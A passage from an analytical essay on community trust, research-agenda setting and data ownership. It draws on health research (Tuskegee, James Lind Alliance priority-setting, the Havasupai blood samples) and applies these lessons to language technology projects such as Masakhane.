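Even if the estimate is right, it concerns visits to doctors in the years after 1972, not decisions about joining research today. Many people now know little about the case. *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* reports a telephone survey of 1,162 adults in Baltimore, New York and San Juan. Only 11.5 per cent of Black respondents could identify the study unprompted, and 37.1 per cent could do so after a prompt. Detailed memory of the study is therefore unlikely to explain most refusals, though Tuskegee may still have an influence because people can inherit mistrust without knowing its origin.

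Recent experience may matter more than historical abuse. *A systematic review and meta synthesis of barriers and facilitators* (2026), on Black women's participation in health research, traces the women's mistrust to their own treatment by health services as well as to history. *Patient and Caregiver Reported Barriers to Cancer Clinical Trial Participation* (2026) found distrust arising from historical abuse in 17 (13 per cent) of the studies it reviewed, and discouragement or a lack of support from families or doctors in 32. These figures count studies rather than patients, so they are only a rough guide to how much each barrier matters.

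### What people do when researchers ask them

Wendler, Kington and colleagues (2005), in *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, took a more direct approach. They looked for studies that recorded the race or ethnicity of everyone they had invited as well as of everyone who had joined. They found 20, covering the decisions of more than 70,000 people, mostly in the United States. The consent rate is the number who agreed divided by the number invited:

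| Type of study | White | African American | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 surveys | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| 10 clinical trials | 41.8% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| 7 surgery trials | 47.8% | 65.8% (all minorities together) | – |

Only the difference between Hispanic and white patients in the clinical trials was statistically significant. The number of people invited differed much more. Researchers running a heart surgery trial in the late 1970s invited 2,065 white patients and 30 patients from all minority groups combined. Wendler and colleagues calculated from the make-up of the American population that the researchers should have invited about 356 minority patients. Thirteen of the 30 (43.3 per cent) agreed to take part, against 37.1 per cent of the white patients, but 13 people are far too few to show that minority patients were more willing. Anyone who looked only at the final list of participants,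 however, would have concluded that minority patients were reluctant.

Wynia and Gamble objected that the studies were too different to combine. Most of the 70,000 people had only answered surveys. In half of the clinical trials, fewer than 50 minority patients were asked to take part, and one of the largest trials was designed to appeal to minority patients. Wynia and Gamble also pointed out that patients in a clinic have already trusted at least one doctor enough to come in, while people who stay away are never invited. In *Authors' Reply* (2006), Wendler and Emanuel agreed that little could be learned from the combined figures. But they answered that they had measured behaviour, not attitudes, and that such varied results were evidence against the belief that minorities consistently refuse to take part.

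The best objection is the one about people who stay away, because it means that mistrust and not being invited to join studies may be parts of the same problem. If news of the Tuskegee study did keep some Black men away from doctors, it also kept them off the lists researchers recruit from. Those who still came to the clinic might have agreed to take part as readily as anyone else. A friendlier recruiter at the clinic would then make little difference, because the people who mistrust medicine most would never meet her.

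Later evidence is mixed. In a small survey, *Disparities in awareness of and willingness to participate in cancer clinical trials* found that 15 of the 26 white cancer survivors who had been offered a trial accepted, but only 10 of the 59 Black survivors did. *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* found a much smaller gap in surveys from 2011 to 2021, with 58.4 per cent of Black respondents and 64.7 per cent of white ones willing to join research that involved taking medicine. *Exploring Racial Disparities in Awareness and Perceptions of Oncology Clinical Trials* found no significant difference between Black and other patients in their intention to join a cancer trial. *Asian Americans are less willing than other racial groups to participate* reports the difference stated in its title. Attitudes sometimes differ between racial groups, but a researcher cannot predict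 how people will answer from their race alone.

Many patients of every background are never asked to join a clinical trial. According to *Disparities in Clinical Trial Participation*, doctors or researchers had asked only 96 of 300 cancer patients at a medical centre in the American Midwest to join one. Of those 96, 81 agreed.

### If access is the obstacle

*Why Are Ethnic Minorities Under-Represented in US Research Studies?*, a commentary on the work by Wendler and colleagues, notes that researchers have often blamed the under-represented groups themselves, with little evidence. A team that blames a group's attitudes will spend its money on persuasion. If access is the main obstacle, the money should go to inviting more people, choosing sites they can reach, and paying for travel and childcare. A speech project might record in the evening, send someone who speaks the dialect, and pay for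 the mobile data needed to upload recordings.

A team that keeps a record of whom it invites can tell whether a group is underrepresented because too few were invited or because too many declined. Suppose it has recordings from 1,000 people, of whom only 20 speak a certain dialect. If it invited 40 dialect speakers and 1,960 others, half of each group agreed, and the obvious remedy is to invite more dialect speakers. If it invited 400 dialect speakers to get those 20, only 5 per cent agreed, and something about the project is putting them off. The final dataset looks the same in both cases, so the team needs to keep the list of invitations, or at least the number invited from each group.

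A high acceptance rate does not prove that people trust the team or that the team deserves their trust. Wendler and colleagues suggest that some Americans may join trials because they have no other way to see a doctor. Similarly, someone who needs money for this week's rent may record her voice for a company she distrusts. Teams should still pay people fairly, but they should not judge their own trustworthiness by how many people accept the payment.

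The claim about past abuse already appears in discussions of AI. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, argue that justified mistrust keeps marginalised communities out of the data used to train medical AI, which then works less well for them. This is plausible, but they also cite a survey in which 64 per cent of racial and ethnic minority patients were comfortable with their medical data being used to train AI. Developers should respect the wishes of the rest, and should also check whether the patients who are comfortable were ever asked to contribute their data.

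People's willingness to join a medical trial is an imperfect guide to their willingness to give speech or text. A trial may offer a patient treatment, while a speech project often offers a small payment and a product that may never arrive. Giving a recording takes less effort than having surgery, but the speaker may worry about what she said or that someone will imitate her voice. Willingness also depends on who is asking. Te Hiku refused outside developers, for example, so the question of whether Māori speakers are willing to share their speech has no single answer.

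### Measuring trust in online communities

Language researchers often study or collect what people write on websites, usually without meeting them. In *Beyond the Individual*, Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) asked members of four online communities how they wanted researchers to treat them. The four were Wikipedia; InTheRooms, an addiction-recovery site; CaringBridge, where patients and carers post health updates; and r/AskHistorians, a question-and-answer forum. The team held nine two-hour workshops with 64 people, including ordinary members, organisers and researchers.

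Participants described harms that a review of risks to individuals can miss. Each survey takes only a few minutes, for example, but hundreds of them use up time that volunteers would have spent editing articles. Researchers also tend to approach the same active members repeatedly. All four communities opposed deception, which university ethics committees often permit when the risk to each person is small. Zent and colleagues built a framework from these discussions with four tasks: teach researchers the community's norms, oversee the limits that nobody may cross, return something of value, and avoid exhausting the community's time and goodwill. They describe the framework as theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that following it prevents harm.

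They also asked participants, before and after the workshops, what kind of trust existed between their community and the university's research team:

| Type of trust | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 2% | 2% |
| Neutral, still getting to know each other | 22% | 8% |
| Based on a person's title or role | 15% | 5% |
| Enough to work together for a limited purpose | 23% | 23% |
| By proxy, through someone already trusted | 12% | 8% |
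| Reflective, able to survive mistakes and disagreements | 26% | 54% |

The share who chose reflective trust roughly doubled, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Zent and colleagues report proportions without the number of answers or a statistical test, and their study had no comparison group. The participants had volunteered, and the team had worked with their communities before. Participants took the second survey after a friendly discussion and gave their answers to the people who had led that discussion. Someone who says after two hours that a relationship could survive a serious mistake is making a prediction, because no such mistake has happened yet.

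Zent and colleagues had also planned to include the community that develops Linux, the free operating system. That community had banned their university, the University of Minnesota, from contributing in 2021, after other researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code as an experiment. A community partner advised the team to stay away because of this harm. The figures therefore leave out the group with the best reason to distrust the university, much as the interviews by Jagosh and colleagues leave out the defunct partnerships. Zent and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this omission.

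More fundamentally, the survey measured trust, not trustworthiness. A skilled moderator could have produced the same rise in trust for a team that planned to ignore everything it heard. To learn whether the participants were right to trust the researchers, someone would have to check a year later what the researchers had done.

### What AIM-AHEAD asks of researchers

AIM-AHEAD is a programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up in 2021 to bring under-represented researchers and communities into health AI. *Developing Ethics and Equity Principles, Terms, and Engagement Tools* (Hendricks-Sturrup, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) sets out five principles that the programme's ethics group spent two years agreeing on: build trust with communities, design AI with intention, create it together instead of dictating, build capacity, and reset the rules. The first principle requires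 researchers to earn trust through long relationships and to share power. The group also wants AI developers to assess their own reliability.

Some of the advice is hard to apply because people could disagree about whether engagement was "authentic". Other parts are specific enough to check. Researchers should disclose who sponsors and invests in a project and who may benefit from it in the short, medium and long term. They should be open about gaps in the data and what a model cannot do. They should also limit substituting computational methods for information that only strong community engagement could provide, which would rule out replacing a dialect's speakers with simulated ones.

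The group's members were researchers and fellows in the programme, not representatives of the communities the principles are meant to protect. They drew on community-driven publications and wrote an interview guide for collecting reactions from others. But communities might have prioritised different things, such as the right to end a project.

### Promises that a community can check

Since a community cannot see a team's intentions, it can judge the team by whether it did what it said it would. NIH's *Tips for Inclusive Community-Engaged Research* advises communities to ask a university for references from earlier community partners and to look at how its researchers shared their findings. A language technology team could volunteer this information, including the name of a partner who was unhappy with the team.

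Promises about money are the easiest to check. One academic told Jagosh and colleagues that trust comes up "every time a resource decision is made". A team should state how much it will pay, when, and what share of the budget the community will control, and then let its partners see the accounts. It should make modest promises it can keep rather than promise a free recogniser or permanent jobs that depend on the next grant. *Barriers and facilitators to recruitment, engagement, and retention of underrepresented populations* (2026), a review of dementia-prevention research, lists both unfulfilled promises and deliberate abuse as causes of mistrust.

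Reporting back is nearly as easy to check if the team sets a date. Zent and colleagues' participants wanted results in plain language, posted where members would find them and not behind a journal's paywall. They also wanted records of failed projects, so that the next team would not repeat them. A speech team could return to the places where it recorded and play examples of what the recogniser gets right and wrong. It should go back even if the product does not work, because people who hear nothing may reasonably assume the team took their recordings and left.

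Accepting refusal is the hardest promise to keep, because the team loses something each time someone refuses. Zent and colleagues advise researchers to name alternative communities in their grant applications, so that they are under less pressure to continue when a community withdraws. A speech team should also forbid its recruiters to follow up people who decline, as the staff in Kilifi did. It can publish how many people refused or withdrew, and how long it took to delete their recordings. If nobody has refused, the team should find out whether people knew they could refuse.

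## Who sets the research agenda

A team can keep every promise it makes to a community and still spend years on a problem that hardly anyone there cares about. Members may be free to refuse the project, but that doesn't let them choose a different one. A research agenda is the set of questions that researchers and funders choose to work on. An inclusive agenda is one that the people affected help choose, including people researchers rarely hear from.

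A project can recruit inclusively and still study questions that its participants would not have chosen. A trial of two asthma inhalers could enrol patients of every age, income and ethnic group, even though most of them wanted to know whether breathing exercises would help. A company could record every dialect in a country for voice shopping, even though many speakers would rather have had help with letters from the tax office. Counting the participants would not reveal the problem in either case. In *Dismantling colonial legacies* (2025), a member of a London centre for health in humanitarian crises said that the centre's questions were "all designed at Keppel Street", the university's address.

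### How a priority-setting partnership works

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit organisation founded in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on questions for research. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) puts the number of its partnerships at more than 200. Each covers one topic, such as eczema or life after stroke, and only organisations without a commercial interest in the topic may pay for it. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, and Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, describe the procedure:

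1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group with an adviser from the Alliance. It often has around 12 members, according to *UK general practice service delivery research priorities*.
2. The group runs a survey with an open question, such as what people would like research to find out about asthma.
3. An information specialist merges similar answers into a long list of 40 to 70 questions, and the steering group checks the result.
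4. The specialist removes questions that research has already answered.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians vote in a second survey, which cuts the list to between 20 and 30.
6. At a final workshop, small mixed groups discuss the remaining questions and rank them in up to three rounds. Facilitators move people between groups and combine the rankings after each round, and then the whole workshop agrees on a top ten.
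7. The partnership publishes the list, tries to interest funders and keeps track of what happens.

In the fourth step, the specialist looks for systematic reviews from the past three years. A systematic review combines all the reliable studies of a question. A question stays on the list if there is no such review, or if the review's confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data) includes the possibility of no effect. For example, a question would stay if a review estimated that a treatment changes the number of asthma attacks by anything from 25 per cent fewer to 5 per cent more. This rule is a little crude, because it would also keep a question with a range from 1 per cent fewer to 1 per cent more, which most people would take as a fairly clear answer.

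### How far research differs from what patients want

The Alliance grew partly out of a study of research on knee arthritis. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon and colleagues (2000) found that 59 per cent of treatment studies concerned drugs and 26 per cent surgery. They also asked patients and clinicians what they wanted researchers to study. Of the 67 respondents, 24 put knee replacement first and 14 chose education and advice. Surgery was not neglected, so the mismatch lay mainly in the large number of drug studies and the shortage of research on helping people live with the disease.

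Crowe and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale. They took the priorities of the first 14 partnerships and compared the treatments in them with those in a random sample of trials that recruited in Britain and were registered from 2003 to 2012. These are the figures from their later correction:

| Kind of treatment | Partnerships' priorities (126 treatments) | Non-commercial trials (1,069) | Commercial trials (798) |
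|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, including exercise, psychological therapy, education and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The last row may understate patients' and clinicians' interest in drugs, because it includes priorities that named no treatment, such as how to reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and the answer might turn out to be a drug. The trials also covered all of medicine, while the partnerships dealt with particular conditions such as tinnitus and pressure ulcers. These problems could explain much of the difference from non-commercial trials. They could hardly explain the 86 per cent for commercial trials, but companies have an obvious reason to test products they can sell.

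Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20 per cent of research relevant to people on or near dialysis addressed their top ten questions. But in *Cutting the research pie*, patients with blood cancers, their carers and health professionals divided an imaginary research budget in broadly similar ways. Researchers therefore can't assume either agreement or disagreement with patients.

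The way funders distribute money also affects which questions researchers study. Crowe and colleagues cite an analysis of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and charities mostly waited for researchers to propose trials, and mainly funded drug trials and work on cancer and heart disease. Government health departments more often chose a topic first and then invited proposals, and their trials covered far more kinds of treatment and illness.

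### Whether the lists changed what funders paid for

Some lists did lead to new research. The asthma partnership put breathing exercises among its priorities, and a funder then paid for a randomised trial of them. The chair of a national group of lung researchers said the subject would never have come up without the partnership.

Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships and heard less encouraging accounts. Researchers mostly used a partnership's top ten priorities to strengthen the case for studies they had already planned. Nobody described a researcher who had changed plans because of a list. Some interviewees worried that applicants would present a favourite idea as fitting a broad priority. Seven years after the Lyme disease partnership finished, no British research had addressed its questions, while nine projects had addressed questions from the hearing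 loss partnership. Staley and Crowe had both worked with such partnerships for years, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

Research priorities can also change meaning before they are funded. A partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment, and funders thought this meant studying parents who are mentally ill. In another case, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, Britain's main public funder of applied health research, asked for a survey of how the health service manages continence problems in disabled children. Parents pointed out that this would miss everything families do at home. Their version won the grant, and two of them became co-investigators.

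The most complete comparison of a priority list with actual research spending is on childhood cancer. A partnership had chosen 23 questions for research. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance …*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) compared these questions with 452 studies that British funders had paid for since January 2020, at a total cost of nearly £113 million. Finding effective and kinder treatments was an aim of 365 studies. Five of the 23 questions received no funding, including how to make being in hospital a better experience, which the children themselves had ranked first.

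The alignment is weaker than it looks, even for the priorities that received funding. All 452 studies fitted at least one priority, which suggests that the broadest questions would have covered almost any cancer research. However, the children's examples included better food, toys and internet access, which a hospital can improve without waiting for a study.

Doctors who set their own research priorities seem to have an easier time getting them studied. A network of children's emergency researchers in Britain and Ireland published its priorities in 2015, and its members have since addressed most of them. The network had not asked patients or families, but it could carry out the research itself. Patients depend on others to act on their priorities, and it's hard for them to find out who has. According to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research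 and Care*, large funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report how much of their research addresses patients' priorities.

### Power inside the priority-setting process

The ethicist Bridget Pratt has studied how researchers can share power when they choose questions. In *Developing a toolkit for engagement practice* (2020), she warns that involving communities at this stage can be tokenistic if nobody pays attention to power and diversity. In *Sharing power in global health research* (2021), she argues for sharing power on grounds of social justice, which requires researchers to address the health needs of disadvantaged people, help them take part in decisions, and listen to those whom others have ignored. Her toolkit, summarised in *Advancing hypertensive disorders of pregnancy management*, has four worksheets that take a team through choosing its partners, sharing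 authority with them, deciding whether to involve the wider community, and designing the process.

*How is inclusiveness in health systems research priority-setting affected when community organizations …* (Pratt, Srinivas and Seshadri, 2022) describes a project led by the Sangha, the district organisation of the Soliga, an Indigenous people of the forested hills of Karnataka in southern India. The project aimed to choose ways of improving health care for mothers and babies. Local investigators visited Soliga households across the district and talked to more pregnant women and young mothers than men, so women were well represented up to that point.

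The workshop that set the priorities had 57 men and three women. Women leaders called for action against alcoholism, but the grant was for maternal and child health services, so the researchers hinted that this would need other funding. One of them described the hinting as "exercising our power". The project eventually chose a telephone helpline, which a male leader had proposed. A researcher thought women would have preferred something more practical. Two of the paper's three authors had helped run the project, which makes their criticism more believable.

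The Sangha reached every Soliga settlement, and everyone had a chance to speak at its meetings. But few women sat on its district committee, because travelling to meetings was difficult for anyone with children at home and the Sangha could not afford a regular travel allowance. The research team could have paid for travel and invited equal numbers of men and women. It could also have told everyone at the start what the grant would not cover.

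### How language technology gets its agenda

NLP has no equivalent of the James Lind Alliance. The field's agenda results from many separate decisions about data, tests, money and publication, and the people who make them may never have thought of themselves as setting an agenda.

Much of the research agenda depends on benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare their systems. A language can enter a multilingual benchmark only if someone has already collected and labelled enough text in it. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) uses Wikipedia, a common source of such text, to illustrate the problem. In May 2020 Afrikaans had 17.5 million speakers and 91,002 articles, while Zulu had 27.8 million speakers and 2,219 articles. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none. A student who needs a publishable result within a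 year has good reason to choose Afrikaans, and her work will make Afrikaans easier to work on for the next student.

Funders and reviewers also influence the agenda. Reviewers tend to value methods that work across many languages, and a tool that one town needs may seem too small to publish. The most frequent supporters of research on African languages include the US National Science Foundation, Google and South Africa's National Research Foundation, according to *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025). These funders' priorities may be excellent, but speakers of languages such as Luo didn't choose those priorities.

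### Masakhane

The best-known attempt to set the research agenda differently is Masakhane, a network of volunteers who set out to build machine translation for African languages. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five main NLP conferences were African.

Masakhane began with people who met at an African machine-learning school, local meetups and universities, and spread through Twitter, workshops and the press. Anyone could join, with or without a degree. Members met by video every week, published notes for those who missed the meeting, and voted on the agenda. Beginners followed a tutorial on training a translation model with Google's online computing service. With some mentoring, someone who joined because she wanted school materials in her own language could end up building the translation system. Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20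 countries had joined.

Members also chose the languages. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, each for the language pair its contributor valued most. Most were for translation from English into one of 39 African languages, and 16 of the target languages were in the lowest category of a standard ranking of digital resources. Other members started new collections of text. Nigerian members translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses and religious stories, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a colleague obtain parliamentary texts that were officially public but hard to access.

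Eleven members then checked the translations, often with help from family and friends, and corrected 707 sentences in nine languages in ten days. The results made the usual test look unreliable. The Yoruba and Igbo systems were trained on about the same amount of text and scored similarly on religious writing (38.6 and 34.9 out of 100 for overlap with a human translation). On a COVID-19 questionnaire, measured against the volunteers' corrections, Yoruba scored 85.9 and Igbo 11.9. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the gap to the mix of Igbo's many dialects in the training text. The volunteers may also have contributed to it, since accepting a clumsy sentence raises the score. The two who checked Hausa agreed with each other only moderately.

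Masakhane's members had much more control over their questions than participants in most AI projects, but they had to train most of their systems on a collection of religious texts written for missionary purposes, because little else was available for many of the languages. The members were also self-selected, with internet access and an interest in technology. Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, call the project's success "unparalleled" but note that technologists drove it, and they recommend offline discussions with other speakers about its goals. Luo-speaking engineers know far more about Luo than engineers in California do, but other Luo speakers, such as farmers, might have asked for something other than translation.

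### African-language research after Masakhane

Belay and colleagues counted about 2,200 papers on African NLP from 2005 to 2025, with a sharp rise after 2019. They attribute the rise to groups such as Masakhane and to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which made useful results possible with less data. Nobody can use publication counts to separate the two effects. Several of Belay's co-authors belong to these groups, which may affect how they assign credit, but the growth itself is not in doubt.

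The growth has not given African institutions control of the field. Most of the top-publishing institutions are outside Africa, and the universities of Pretoria and Stellenbosch publish the most within it. Topics have also followed international fashion. Papers on text generation rose from 14 in 2022 to 40 in 2024, as language models became popular, while papers on recognising names in text fell from 18 in 2023 to five in 2024. Only 4.3 per cent of the sentences describing a contribution in the abstracts offered new knowledge about people or communities.

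Large collaborations don't necessarily turn newcomers into researchers either. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) examined NLP's main archive, where the number of papers with more than 15 authors rose from 37 in 2020 to 135 in 2025. They report that first-time authors had almost no chance of publishing there again, and ask how much participatory projects help junior researchers' careers. The archive covers only part of the field, and the most recent authors have had little time to write a second paper. More than ten Masakhane participants later published at workshops. Still, a project that recruits junior researchers by promising them a start in research should find out what happened to the previous group.

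### Asking reviewers to judge the engagement

Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, interviewed 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All 17 said that a project must start from a community's need, and that recognising that need takes a long relationship with the community. Most thought communities mainly wanted to pass on their culture through language. Interviewees often suggested modest projects, such as tools for searching old recordings, or support for Aboriginal English and Kriol, which many people use at school and in clinics. Several distrusted apps and wanted projects to store their data in a lasting archive.

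Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 17 researchers were not Indigenous and that none came from a Torres Strait Islander community. Their study is therefore good evidence of what experienced researchers have learned, but much weaker evidence of what communities want.

Cooper and colleagues propose that reviewers of papers on Indigenous languages treat the community engagement process as a core criterion, instead of looking mainly at accuracy scores. This could change behaviour quickly, because researchers need publications. But reviewers see only what the researchers wrote, and health researchers have already learned to attach a patients' priority to a plan they already had. Reviewers would need to ask for details such as who proposed the question, when the team first met the community, and what the team changed as a result.

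Ousidhoum and colleagues examined the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual NLP and NLP for "low-resource" languages, which have little digital data. Serving a particular community was a stated goal of 55 per cent of the papers, and reducing inequality of 48 per cent. By their assessment, 42 per cent relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, unproved threats or the researchers' own earlier work. Seventy-six papers cited previous NLP research to support their aims, and only nine cited polls or research from other fields. About a fifth of the datasets and other products unambiguously belonged to large technology companies.

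Ousidhoum and colleagues also compared ten of these papers with ten on English or Chinese that dealt with the same tasks. The papers on English and Chinese mostly promised better performance. Those on other languages more often promised to help with disaster relief, illiteracy or ethnic tension, sometimes when they offered only a new test. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest that authors and reviewers ask whether anyone would make the same claim about English.

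The percentages probably overstate the problem in the field as a whole, because the search for papers used terms such as "revival" and "decolonization". Reviewers may also be partly responsible, if they ask for a justification of work on Yoruba that they would not ask for with work on English. It should be enough to say that a Yoruba dataset will help people study Yoruba. A team that also claims the dataset will serve Yoruba speakers should be able to say which speakers asked for it or how the team knows they need it.

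### What people do not know to ask for

People cannot request a technology they have never heard of. Somebody who has only used a basic phone is unlikely to ask for a searchable archive of her grandfather's radio programmes. Mukhija and colleagues recognise this problem, and add that people may also expect too much of a system they have only heard about. They suggest techniques from economics, such as asking people to choose among possible products described by their features and prices. One of their examples offers a choice between a $100 spelling checker in the user's own language and a $30 voice search in English.

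Asking people what they would pay for a product has a serious drawback, because a shopkeeper can offer more than a labourer who needs it more. Asking about their problems avoids some of this. A farmer who knows nothing about speech recognition may still know that he can't read the label on a pesticide, and researchers should defer to him on that. They can then bring existing tools for people to try, even if the tools make mistakes, as several of the Australian interviewees recommended.

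Some scientists also fear that community priorities would crowd out basic research. One of the people Staley and colleagues interviewed said that patients would never raise certain scientific questions that might be key to medical progress. This is true of language technology too. No language community asked for the transformer, yet it has probably done more for African languages than most projects designed to help them.

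Basic research does not seem to be in much danger, however. None of the charities in Staley's study funded only the partnerships' priorities, and three-quarters of the childhood cancer studies were laboratory work and other research done before trials in patients. Funders can let researchers follow their curiosity with part of the budget and reserve another part for questions that communities have chosen. A mathematician who wants a more efficient way to train models does not need a village's permission, but if she applies for money set aside to help that village, its residents should have a say in how she spends it.

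### A top ten for one language

The Alliance's procedure would need some changes to work for a language community. For example, a university and a local radio station might want to know what to build for speakers of a mostly spoken language with 200,000 speakers. They could form a steering group of 12, including farmers, a nurse, a teacher, a deaf resident and two engineers, and accept no money from companies that might sell the result. Because many speakers don't read, the group would collect answers aloud at markets and clinics. It would ask what people find difficult because of language, without mentioning technology.

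For the evidence check, a search of published papers would not be enough, since a system can have a good score and still fail in the local clinic. The group finds the existing tools and has speakers try them:

| Difficulty | What the group finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can't read the clinic's text messages | Existing software reads them aloud but garbles the names of medicines | Keeps it on the list |
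| Families can't find old recordings in the radio archive | No tool can search speech in this language | Keeps it on the list |
| Phones lack some of the language's letters | A free keyboard exists, but few people know about it | Removes it and shows people how to install the keyboard |
| The court has no interpreter | The court could hire one | Removes it and takes the complaint to the court |

Before the second vote, the radio station holds open evenings where people can try similar tools made for other languages. The group counts the votes in total and also separately by gender and by age, to see who would lose out.

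Who attends the final workshop can decide the result. If every woman ranks the clinic messages first and every man ranks them eighth, their average rank in a workshop like the Soliga one, with three women and 57 men, is 7.65. With 30 women and 30 men, the average is 4.5, which could easily move the messages from the bottom of the list to the top half without anyone changing their mind.

The engineers could easily go wrong when turning the winning difficulty into a project. They might read "clinic messages" as a request for medical translation, build a benchmark and publish a good score, while patients who can't read still have to ask a neighbour what the message says. Two of those patients should therefore join the project team and be present when it writes the grant application. The funder should promise the money before the first survey, so that nobody has to seek funding after the list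 of difficulties is made.

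## Who owns the data and who benefits

Even a project that speakers chose themselves will need their recordings, and somebody will hold them after the project ends. Researchers usually ask for individual consent: each speaker signs a form, and the team leaves out anyone who refuses. But members of a group share genes, customs and a language, so what one person gives away can affect the others. If 30 of a language's 4,000 speakers sell their recordings to a company, the company may be able to build a speech recogniser that transcribes the phone calls of the other 3,970.

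Research can harm a group even after names are removed from its members' samples. According to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, American rules on human subjects research exempt samples that researchers can no longer link to identifiable people, but the samples may still carry the group's name. A report that a small tribe has a high rate of mental illness can stigmatise all its members, including those who never gave blood.

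Data sovereignty is a people's authority over how data about them or made by them is collected, used and shared. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that for Indigenous peoples it mainly concerns the rights of groups, which privacy law seldom recognises.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 some members asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University whom they trusted, why diabetes was increasing among them. Researchers had found a genetic link to diabetes in another tribe, so Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. She also wanted to study schizophrenia, but Martin reportedly told her that he doubted the tribe would be interested (Sterling, 2011, *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*).

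Sterling reports that about 100 of the tribe's roughly 650 members signed a consent form, while *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts the number at about 400 between 1990 and 1994. According to the form, the research would "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Most signers had not finished high school, and many spoke English as a second language. They believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research.

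The researchers did not find the link. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, they dropped the diabetes work in 1991 without telling the tribe their conclusions, but kept collecting and using blood. Markow and others at the university used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding, alcoholism and the tribe's migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The university's Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding as highly taboo topics in Havasupai culture.

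The tribe found out by chance in March 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a tribal leader, attended a graduate student's presentation based on the samples. The student admitted that he had no consent to use them for his work on evolution and migration, according to the *Tilousi opening brief* (2008), which her lawyers filed. The tribe and dozens of its members sued. Judge Johnsen writes in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation* that a lower court first ruled against them because it thought they had not given proper notice of their claims. The appeals court let the cases go ahead in 2008.

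The university settled in April 2010. It paid $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each, and returned the blood samples. It also promised scholarships and help getting federal money for a clinic. Sterling reports that the university had already spent about $1.7 million on its defence.

Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the consent form was good enough. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, note that this left a difficult question open for genetic research. The university could reasonably argue that "behavioral disorders" includes schizophrenia, but it is much harder to argue that the phrase includes ancient migration. A form can also permit research that the people signing it did not understand they were allowing.

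A more precise consent form would have helped. *To Share or Not to Share* distinguishes consent to one defined purpose, general consent to future research, and tiered consent, in which donors choose which uses to allow and can ask to be contacted again. On a tiered form, a speaker might allow a clinic to use her recordings for speech recognition, refuse any imitation of her voice, and ask to be contacted about any other use.

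But tiered consent still leaves each decision to an individual. If one Havasupai donor had agreed to the migration study, its conclusions would still have been about the whole tribe. The Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* offers the sensible rule that the less precisely people have defined their consent, the stronger the governance should be. If nobody can list the future uses of a set of recordings, the speakers should at least know who will decide on those uses.

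### When recordings become training data

Suppose elders gave interviews about fishing to a local radio station in the 1990s, and a company now uses the tapes to train a speech recogniser. The elders might not find out until a grandchild recognises a voice on the tapes. As in the Havasupai case, people gave something for one purpose, an institution kept it, and someone else used it for another.

The comparison is weaker for text on the public web. Someone who posts a recipe expects strangers to read it, although she may not expect a company to train a model on it. Unlike a blood sample, the recipe can be collected without a needle and reveals nothing about her relatives' health. A voice recording falls somewhere between the two, because it can identify the speaker and let others imitate her.

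Web text also has a great many authors. The Havasupai had a tribal council that could approve research and go to court, but no council can give permission on behalf of all the millions of Yoruba speakers in several countries. Ideas about owning a language also vary. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that some Indigenous communities regard their language as belonging to the land, and that local ideas of ownership can extend to every use of a language.

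Language data, however, is harder to withdraw than blood samples. The university could return the blood, but a company that deletes its recordings still has the model it trained on them, and reliably removing their influence usually means training the model again. If the company has published the model, it cannot recall the copies. Permission therefore matters more before training than before many laboratory studies.

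The health rules fit best when a team collects recordings from a community it can identify and meet. For text written by thousands of scattered authors, it would be more realistic to require companies to disclose their sources and to let groups object.

### The rules that communities have written

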